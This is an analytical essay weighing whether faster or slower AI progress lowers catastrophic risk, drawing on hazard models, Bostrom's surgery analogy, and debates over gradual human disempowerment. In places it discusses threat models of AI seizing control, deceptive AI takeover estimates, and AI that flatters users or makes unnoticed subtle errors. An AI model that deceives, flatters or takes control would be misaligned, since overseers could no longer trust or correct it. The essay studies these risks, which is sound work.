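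In the discussion that followed, one critic offered warships as a counterexample. A 1922 treaty nearly stopped battleship construction, while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty lapsed and war came, the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly. Heninger found possible signs of an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the navies of the other great powers. The figures were also unreliable, in places wrong by a factor of about ten, and countries at war build more ships anyway. Another critic said that in AI itself, better hardware has often let researchers quickly beat the previous best results by trying methods that used to be impractical.

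Heninger's search is good evidence that bans don't normally produce an overhang. It is weaker evidence about a short pause that companies choose, because investors and engineers would probably stay and the chips would keep arriving. But a short pause doesn't build much of an overhang. With the same numbers as before, a three-month pause leaves 41 percent more compute, and work resumes only 19 percent faster. The danger is greatest when a pause is long enough for compute to pile up but so clearly temporary that everyone keeps preparing for its end.

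### When the public no longer sees the frontier

Society learns about the frontier from iterative deployment only if companies release models close to it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. The public had a similar model within about two months, so public releases still came in fairly small steps.

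By November the gap between released and unreleased models looked larger. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. People inside both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

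Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to keep growing. Even if the release delay stays constant, the gap widens as progress accelerates. If capability doubles every eight months, a model released to the public four months late is behind by a factor of 1.4. If capability doubles every two months, the same delay puts it behind by a factor of four.

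Patel also expects the delay before release to grow. Preparing a release takes legal review, misuse filters and extra training for tasks such as designing slides, none of which helps a company build its next model. Releases that put people out of work may also provoke a backlash from the public or the government. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first has little reason to take on this work and risk for some extra sales today.

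When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it protected users from a model it did not yet trust. But holding back a model for safety can also make the next public release a bigger jump in capability if the company keeps improving its models in the meantime.

Amodei has proposed that a company wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel builds on this proposal by requiring the company to release the model during that time, so that no model could work on its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model publicly, it has even less justification for letting that model build the next one.

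That argument is persuasive about loss of control, where weak monitoring is at least as dangerous inside the company as outside, but less persuasive about misuse. A model that does whatever its users ask might be fairly safe if only vetted employees can use it, but very dangerous if a terrorist can. Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards before release, but safeguards for some models may take much longer than 90 days.

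Frequent small releases could also make people pay less attention, because they get used to each model before the next one arrives. Supporters answer that people pay attention to what they can use. Patel expects public releases to get the attention of voters and governments, and Altman argued in 2023 that people need to experience the benefits and dangers for themselves. This argument works best against keeping models secret, since people can't react to a model they have never heard of. It doesn't show that many small releases would alarm people as much as one large one.

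Outside inspection could make up for part of what the public no longer sees. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Inspectors can warn the public that a large step is coming, but schools, courts and hospitals still have to learn from the models they can use.

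## The case that faster growth can lower total risk

Most supporters of early release would still like takeoff to be slow. Some economists go further and argue that faster technological growth can make a catastrophe less likely. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, give the fullest version of this argument. They write about technology as a whole, not just AI. They start from state hazard, the risk that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology.

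### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology, $A$, and call it $h(A)$. If technology rises at speed $\dot{A}$, a small advance $dA$ takes a time of $dA/\dot{A}$ and adds $h(A)\,dA/\dot{A}$ to the cumulative hazard. The total over every level from today's, $A_0$, upward is

$$H = \int_0^\infty h(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{h(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

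If the hazard rate at each capability level doesn't depend on the speed of growth, doubling that speed at every level halves the cumulative hazard, because people pass through the same dangerous levels but spend half as long at each.

If the hazard is 1 percent a year for 50 years and then disappears, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If growth is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance of survival is 78 percent.

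Faster growth can still look like a mistake to the people living through it. Suppose a society faces a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe for 20 years, then 3 percent for 10 years, and is safe after that. At double speed, its chance of catastrophe in the first 20 years is 22 percent, compared with 18 percent at normal speed, because the most dangerous years come sooner. But by then it is safe, whereas at normal speed it would still have to get through the most dangerous years, which bring the total risk to 39 percent.

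This argument assumes that the danger eventually passes. If the hazard never falls far enough, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, though faster growth may make it come sooner. Stopping growth doesn't help either, because even a small constant hazard adds up. At 0.1 percent a year, a society has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

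That is a good argument against stopping technology forever but a weak one against a pause, because a ten-year pause at a risk of 0.1 percent a year adds only about 1 percentage point to the total risk.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the danger to pass because of the *wealth effect*. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rises while people are too poor to give up much, then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists draw for pollution.

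In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up at each moment to reduce the hazard. The outcome depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being when $\gamma$ is 1, and less than the doubling before it when $\gamma$ is higher. $\gamma$ must be above 1 for the planner to reduce the hazard fast enough to make long-run survival possible. They use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

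They also assume that technology grows by 2 percent a year and that the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year, a figure often cited from the economist Nicholas Stern. With these numbers, the hazard peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten years of fairly low hazard. A leap in AI that added even one percentage point of risk would therefore do more harm than good.

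The safe future in this model is also heavily regulated. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year, because people sacrifice a growing share of their potential consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

The real world has no single planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an earlier version of the argument, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that governments, however rich, spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Rich rivals can afford more safety than poor ones, but also more weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, but they think the policy failure would have to be severe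 and lasting.

The wealth also has to come before the danger. A company could build a dangerous AI system before AI has made most people much richer.

### When AI speeds up and safeguards don't

The argument about exposure works only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show why with a hazard of $A(t)\,x(t)$, where $x(t) = (1+t)^{-2}$ stands for laws and protective tools that improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as $A(t) = (1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative hazard is

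$$\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{-1.5}\,dt = 2$$

and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology instead grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the hazard is $(1+t)^{-0.5}$. This falls so slowly that the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

The same acceleration would help if the safeguards kept up. In the slow case, $x$ equals $A^{-4}$. If that also held in the fast case, the hazard would be $(1+t)^{-4.5}$ and the chance of survival would rise to 75 percent.

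For AI, then, the argument depends heavily on how much the adaptation lag shortens when capabilities grow faster. People who use it to defend rapid AI progress often omit this condition. Pethokoukis (2025), in *AI acceleration*, writes that if safe AI is ten steps away, taking those steps in 5 years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger. He suggests that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But his example works only if the ten steps make AI as safe when taken in 5 years as they would in 20.

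General economic growth may speed up the danger from AI more than the protection against it. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites two arguments that would support this if either is right. Wei Dai argued that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and receives less effort. Yudkowsky argued that developers of unsafe AGI can divide their work among many people more easily than developers of safe AGI can, and gain more from extra computing power.

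Another objection, from a reader in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that the argument probably fails if today's risk is low and AI brings a high enough peak in risk. A high peak alone doesn't defeat the argument, because crossing it faster still means less exposure. The argument would fail if people could lower the peak before reaching it, as most people who want a slowdown hope to do.

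People can also speed up some technologies while slowing others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology would. By the same reasoning, governments could slow frontier AI while speeding up defences against it.

### When speed itself adds danger

If every advance carries a fixed risk, faster growth doesn't change the total risk from those advances. But hurrying may make each advance riskier, for instance because a company runs more experiments at once with the same number of safety staff. Step hazard then rises more than proportionally with speed.

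Suppose the state hazard is $h$ a year and the step hazard is $kv^2$ a year, where $v$ is the number of steps a year. Each step takes $1/v$ years, so the cumulative hazard for each step is

$$\frac{h}{v} + kv$$

Going slowly increases the first term and going fast increases the second. The total is lowest when $v = \sqrt{h/k}$. If $h$ is 1 percent and $k$ is 0.25 percent, the safest speed is two steps a year, with a cumulative hazard of 1 percent per step. The hazard rises to 1.25 percent at one or four steps a year, and to more than 2 percent at eight.

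Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar result in their December 2025 version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter essay. When step hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, the growth rate that minimises risk can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. In 2024 they had written that concern for long-term survival should typically favour faster development. They now say this only of growth below the risk-minimising rate, which they think may be high. Up to that rate, faster growth increases both safety and prosperity.

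A positive rate could still be far below the current one. If $k$ in the example were 100 times as large, the safest speed would be one step every five years. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the result doesn't show whether AI companies are moving too fast or too slowly.

Good policy can make speed less dangerous, because some safety measures cover many experiments at once. Testing a city's wastewater for new diseases, for example, gives the same protection whether one laboratory is working with pathogens or ten. But other measures, such as protective equipment, must be provided for each laboratory, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model exaggerates the savings from shared measures.

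### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Another argument for speed is that AI might save lives. According to Pethokoukis, the economist Chad Jones found that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. But Jones made an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because they might reasonably accept more danger in exchange.

Bostrom develops this idea in his 2026 paper, where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some critics make. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

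On his assumptions, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If $p$ is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

$$(1-p)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

This threshold depends heavily on the promise of very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would fall to 33 percent.

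People could also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting reduces $p$, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when $p$ has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where $m_0$ is today's death rate of 1/40 a year, $m_1$ is the later rate of 1/1400, and $r$ is the rate at which research reduces the risk. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

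| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress therefore both favour an early launch. If progress is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is fast, researchers finish most of the work quickly. Long waits make sense only at rates in between, and even then the launch date the formula gives can carry a high risk. For example, launching after the 9.4-year wait has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

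Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. Both preferences usually lengthen the wait, but in most cases only modestly.

He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fairly rapid for about another year, and much slower after that. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to hurry first and save a pause of some months or a few years for the end.

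He doesn't endorse any particular policy, partly because a pause could go wrong. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. If it exempted national security, AI development could move into the military, with less public oversight.

### Who counts and who consents

Bostrom's calculation counts only people now alive, so it gives no weight to future generations, whose existence also depends on avoiding extinction. He acknowledges this and leaves future generations to later work, along with stranger questions such as whether AI systems could have moral rights.

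In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this choice alarming, especially from Bostrom, a philosopher known for stressing how many people could live in the distant future. Häggström fears that readers will take Bostrom's paper as a general case for speed, while Bostrom can tell critics that he was only exploring one moral view. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want, because he thinks most would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

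Surgeons normally need their patients' consent, but Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Using averages creates another problem. Bostrom notes that $p$ could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the calculation implies that it would be worth killing almost 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such decisions.

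In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he doesn't hold this moral view all things considered. He thinks philosophers can learn from working out what a single view implies, and he points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. These are reasonable grounds for doing the calculation, but they don't make the result a good basis for policy.

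Other critics object that ordinary medical research might also extend lives by slowing ageing, without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify waiting longer for superintelligence, because people could then survive a long delay.

### Other dangers during a delay

Someone concerned only with catastrophe would not count ordinary deaths as a reason to hurry. The reason would be the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Natural disasters give almost no reason to hurry, since an estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite puts the natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are more serious threats.

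Bostrom's reasoning also applies to this narrower aim. Suppose that these other dangers carry a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. The formula then uses $m_0 = 0.001$ and $m_1 = 0$ in place of the death rates. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen from 50 percent to about 0.9 percent. That takes about 38 years, four times as long as when the formula counts ordinary deaths. Most of the urgency in Bostrom's paper therefore comes from preventing deaths from disease and ageing, not from lowering the risk of catastrophe.

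The case for hurrying is stronger if the other dangers are larger. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, the wait falls to about 17 years. Bostrom thinks the world could become more dangerous just before AGI, because weaker AI systems might help people make biological weapons or push governments towards war. A pause at that stage would prolong the danger and delay stronger AI that might protect against it. Gan examines delays during which the AI systems already in use are hazardous.

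These figures are based on the assumptions that superintelligence would remove the other dangers and that nothing else could. But governments could reduce those dangers by stockpiling vaccines or agreeing to limit nuclear weapons. The more they do, the less risk a delay in AI would add.

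## The case that slow growth makes some risks worse

Slow growth could be dangerous even if no war or pandemic strikes during the delay. People might hand control to AI in steps too small to alarm anyone, and slow growth leaves time for many such steps. This argument applies mostly to the risk of gradual disempowerment.

### How replacing people could end their influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve people partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because economies, cultures and states have always needed human work and thought to run. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

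People earn wages and spend them, so firms have a reason to make what people want. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Labour's share has been stable for over a century. If AI does the work, most people lose the income behind that spending unless governments redistribute it. Firms may automate even if their managers dislike the result, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. Workers also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to manage without AI later.

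Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. Once AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of the world's content, a harmful belief could keep spreading even if it destroyed its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues share Kokotajlo's concern that a government may care less about citizens it doesn't need. They point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and depend less on their citizens' support. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines to keep order could depend on its people even less, and might be able to stop a protest before it grew.

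Losses in one system can spread to the others. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising that make further automation easier. Attempts to fix the problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government shares out the profits from AI, as Plan A does with its citizens' dividend, people can still buy what they need, but they then depend for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

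People might end up richer than they are today but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state treats them. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, places such dangers in a wider class of *accumulative* catastrophes, as distinct from *decisive* ones, which are abrupt, large-scale events such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Accumulative catastrophes build up through smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses, which weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't need that final shock, since institutions could keep working smoothly without serving anyone.

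Kasirzadeh's account doesn't favour fast growth, because disruptions pile up when they arrive faster than society can recover from them.

### Three claims about erosion and speed

People who warn about this kind of erosion often treat three different claims as one: that it can happen without a fast jump in AI capability, that slow growth makes it more likely, and that it would be the largest remaining risk if growth were slow.

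Kulveit and colleagues argue that catastrophe doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capability. Their conclusion calls for "carefully moderating the growth of influence from AI", and they don't recommend faster development. They treat speed as part of the problem, partly because faster cultural change leaves societies less time to develop "antibodies", meaning learned resistance to harmful ideas.

*Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a bleaker version of the same claim. It describes a smooth takeoff in which people roughly control AI at first, defensive technology works, property rights survive and the Earth is a protected zone. It predicts, with only moderate confidence, that ordinary humans would still die out within a few decades.

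Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that gradual disempowerment is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and might take only a few years. It could therefore happen while AI capabilities are growing very fast.

Hardly anyone argues that slow growth makes erosion more likely. A 2020 essay on takeoff speeds gives several reasons to believe it does, but its author still thinks a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall.

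The claim that erosion would be the largest remaining risk has clearer supporters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that if AI develops like earlier technologies, it will probably cause similar harms, such as inequality. On that view, social harms deserve more attention than superintelligence. But inequality alone is not a catastrophe in the sense used here, so their claim is milder than Kulveit and colleagues' warning.

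David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, also ties its scenario to slow growth. In an online discussion of the paper, he describes it as mostly about a sustained period of technological unemployment and accepts that evidence of faster change would be a good objection. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few months, people might lose control of it, or get its help, before prolonged unemployment had weakened their institutions.

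Erosion could be the largest remaining risk even if slow growth made everyone safer. Suppose fast growth carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe from loss of control and 10 percent from erosion, and slow growth cuts the first figure to 5 percent and leaves the second unchanged. Erosion then rises from a quarter of the total risk to two-thirds, while the total falls from 40 to 15 percent. Erosion's larger share would not be a reason to prefer fast growth.

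### How a slow climb could make people careless

An argument against slow growth therefore has to show that slow growth makes erosion worse. It might, because nothing alarming may happen until late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks. Wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. Anyone watching wages or employment for warning signs would see good news for most of that time.

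80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how the process might look to the people in charge. A financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, and a politician's AI advisers help win an election. These early users gain power, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Officials who want to change a public service may find that they no longer understand the systems that run it.

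Years without disaster also build trust. The 2020 essay contrasts playing chess against a much stronger opponent with using a calculator. A player who sees the opponent seem to blunder suspects a trap, but hardly anyone checks a calculator's arithmetic by hand. If AI gave correct answers for years and then began to make occasional subtle errors, its users probably wouldn't notice.

Some of this trust would be reasonable. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is dangerous, and that dangerous AI would cause a visible disaster in 10 percent of years. After ten quiet years, that person should lower the estimate to

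$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5} \approx 26\%$$

But this calculation works only for dangers that produce visible disasters. If the danger is a slow loss of influence, the person should expect ten years without a disaster whether or not AI is dangerous, so the estimate should stay at 50 percent. People who treat the absence of accidents as evidence that every risk from AI is falling will underestimate the risk of this slow loss.

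Dependence on AI makes it harder to change course. According to the essay, societies have sometimes given up technologies, but mostly when the harm was visible or they lost little by stopping. A hospital that has used AI for a decade may no longer employ enough people who can do the work without it.

Small steps may also receive less scrutiny than large ones. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists later checked whether the particle collider at CERN could destroy the world. Both projects had an obvious deadline for checking. A slow takeoff may have no such deadline, so researchers could take each step without a full review. The two cases are only modest evidence, because the reviews found little danger and nobody knows whether worse findings would have stopped the projects.

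All of this makes it plausible that people would give up more influence during a long climb, but a short climb doesn't end the erosion. Suppose people lose 3 percent of their remaining influence each year until AI outperforms them at most work, and 10 percent a year after that. The table shows what they would have left:

| Time until AI outperforms people | Influence left at that point | Influence left after 30 years |
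|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 86% | 6% |
| 20 years | 54% | 19% |

Slow growth looks worse than fast growth when the two are compared at the moment AI overtakes people, but better when they are compared on any fixed date after that. The first comparison could matter more if people make lasting decisions at that moment, such as who controls the strongest systems. If people keep losing influence afterward, slow growth leaves them with more of it for longer. If they use the extra years to regain some influence, the advantage of slow growth increases.

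### More competitors, for longer

A slow takeoff could also let more groups reach dangerous capabilities. A group one year behind the leader has an eighth of the leader's capability if capability doubles every four months, but half if it doubles every year.

The 2020 essay describes a fast takeoff as a gamble on one team's ability to prevent disaster. In a slow takeoff, many teams may build powerful AI, and each could make a fatal mistake. If ten projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing disaster, the combined risk is about 40 percent. The essay adds that a well-behaved AI wouldn't necessarily stop other people from building a dangerous one, and that the owners of a well-behaved AI might keep adjusting its goals until it no longer behaved well.

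But one rushed project could easily be eight times as risky as a careful one, which would make it as dangerous as eight careful projects. A slow takeoff also makes it easier to see which projects are going wrong, and gives outsiders time to step in. Much also depends on who slows down, because followers catch up if only the leading companies hold back, but not if the whole field slows.

Some people think the spread of AI makes catastrophe less likely. Narayanan argues, in slides on AI policy, that keeping the technology among a few actors makes shocks "much more sudden" when they occur. This argument, like the one for iterative deployment, is more convincing for cyberattacks than for engineered pathogens, because a single release of a pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

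Rivals would also have longer to fight over the lead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* finds a reasonable chance that, even in a slow takeoff, one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to overpower everyone else, because a company might need to keep its ideas to itself for only a few years or months. The company could lengthen its lead by lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, but spies, hackers and departing employees could shorten it. Keeping its innovations secret would also deprive the company of income it could have used to stay ahead.

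A longer contest leaves more time for theft, sabotage and war, but the yearly danger may be lower. The total risk of war is about 10 percent whether the annual chance is 1 percent for ten years or 5 percent for two. Slow growth makes war more likely only if the contest lengthens by a larger factor than the yearly risk falls. Kokotajlo expects the yearly risk to fall when rivals stay close together.

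### Whether people would notice and respond

Tom Davidson, who researches how small groups could use AI to seize power, argues that slow dangers are easier to handle. People may discover a sudden takeover too late to stop it, but they have years to understand a gradual loss of influence and respond with the help of capable AI. They also have a strong reason to act if everyone is losing power.

Davidson also doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and chips that produced the income, and governments could tax it. The leaders of the main AI companies and countries could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to make a deal. Davidson therefore thinks a small elite is more likely to end up with power than humans are to lose it entirely. He guesses that all people losing power, even though researchers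 have solved alignment, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that slow growth makes erosion more likely, because a warning is more useful when it comes years ahead. But people also have to be able to act on it. In reply to a similar objection, Duvenaud says the main question is how hard it is to coordinate. If it is too hard, he writes, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Workers can threaten to strike, and soldiers can refuse orders, only while employers and governments need them. If people understand the problem only after they have lost this leverage, understanding it may not help them.

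Davidson's reply also relies on people wanting honest advice. When he tries to make the best case for worrying about gradual disempowerment, he describes a world in which most people choose AI that flatters them and plays down what they are losing. Permanent rule by a small elite would also still be a catastrophe in the sense used here, so this part of his reply mostly moves risk from gradual disempowerment to concentration of power.

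Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse the process, such as people organising to resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

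Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, while China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. People might even react before the most powerful systems exist. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", in which people who expect superintelligence respond strongly enough to change how AI develops.

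These examples show that people are unlikely to lose power smoothly and without opposition, but they don't show that resistance succeeds. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power. Jedlička also accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and doesn't offer a predictive model. Resistance could also lead to conflict, which is another route to catastrophe.

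Jedlička's argument gives some support to slower growth, because people need time to form movements and change laws. But support for AI can also grow in that time. Jedlička expects many people to come to depend on AI for their jobs or become attached to AI companions, and these people may defend the technology against its critics. Slower growth helps resistance only if people organise before this dependence becomes too strong.

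### What researchers could measure

Much of this disagreement continues because nobody tracks human influence well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes scoring it from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low score would amount to permanent disempowerment only if people had also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. People delegate decisions all the time, and this does little harm while they can still take back control.

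Researchers therefore need to measure both how much people still decide and how easily they can reverse a handover to AI. To measure how much people decide, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the proportion of popular content that people create. They also suggest measuring the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether citizens can still understand them. To measure reversibility, researchers could record how often organisations succeed when they try to take work back from AI, and what it costs them.

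These measurements would have to start early. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. It suggests methods like those used in long-running studies and time-series forecasting, which look for trends in repeated measurements.

If influence and reversibility both fell during years of steady AI progress, that would support the claim that erosion doesn't require a sudden jump. To test whether slow growth makes erosion worse, researchers would have to compare places that reached the same level of AI use at different speeds. Comparing them on the same date would mix the effect of speed with the effect of having more AI. Even comparing them at the same level of use would reveal more about the speed of adoption than about the speed of capability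 growth, because firms and countries have access to many of the same models.

It is harder to test whether erosion would be the largest remaining risk, because that depends on estimates for every other route. In the forum discussion of the 2025 paper, one commenter assigns about 40 percent to gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power, and about 10 percent to a direct takeover by deceptive AI. Davidson ranks gradual disempowerment much lower. But the two may disagree less than they seem to, because the commenter's 40 percent includes rule by a small elite, which Davidson counts as a separate and more likely danger.

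## The case that adoption, not capability, sets the pace

Gradual disempowerment depends on how quickly employers and governments hand work over to AI, which may have little to do with how quickly AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the same is true of most of AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities jump. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

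### Why adoption takes so long

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path into use into four stages: researchers invent methods, such as large language models; companies turn the methods into products; people and firms decide to use them; and industries eventually reorganise around them. Suppose a capability takes 2 years to develop, 3 more to become a useful product and 15 more to spread through an industry. If AI companies develop the capability ten times as fast, the total falls only from 20 years to 18.2.

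Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Where mistakes have serious consequences, the need for safety also slows product development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than two decades because companies could safely expand their driving only a little in each round.

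Hospitals also have reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The AI Futures Project reproduces the passage in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to their essay.

Unreliable AI is hard to adopt even when it is very capable. An agent that scores 70 percent on a test might get the same 70 percent of tasks right every time, and a company could hand it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which would make it almost useless for automation. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose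 by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

AI researchers also expect a long lag. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that full automation of labour would not come until 2116. This is weak evidence, because the forecast date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

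### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from its use, not its development. They would build *resilience*, society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the harm, instead of slowing research. Governments could set up early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and pay people who find flaws in the software that schools and hospitals use. Most of these measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

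Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that such limits would gain a few months at most. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. A society that relied on nonproliferation would also be badly exposed if someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one.

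Some of these objections don't apply to a general slowdown. Nonproliferation concentrates AI in a few companies, while a slowdown that binds everyone wouldn't necessarily change who has it. But a slowdown would be as hard to enforce as nonproliferation against developers who ignored it.

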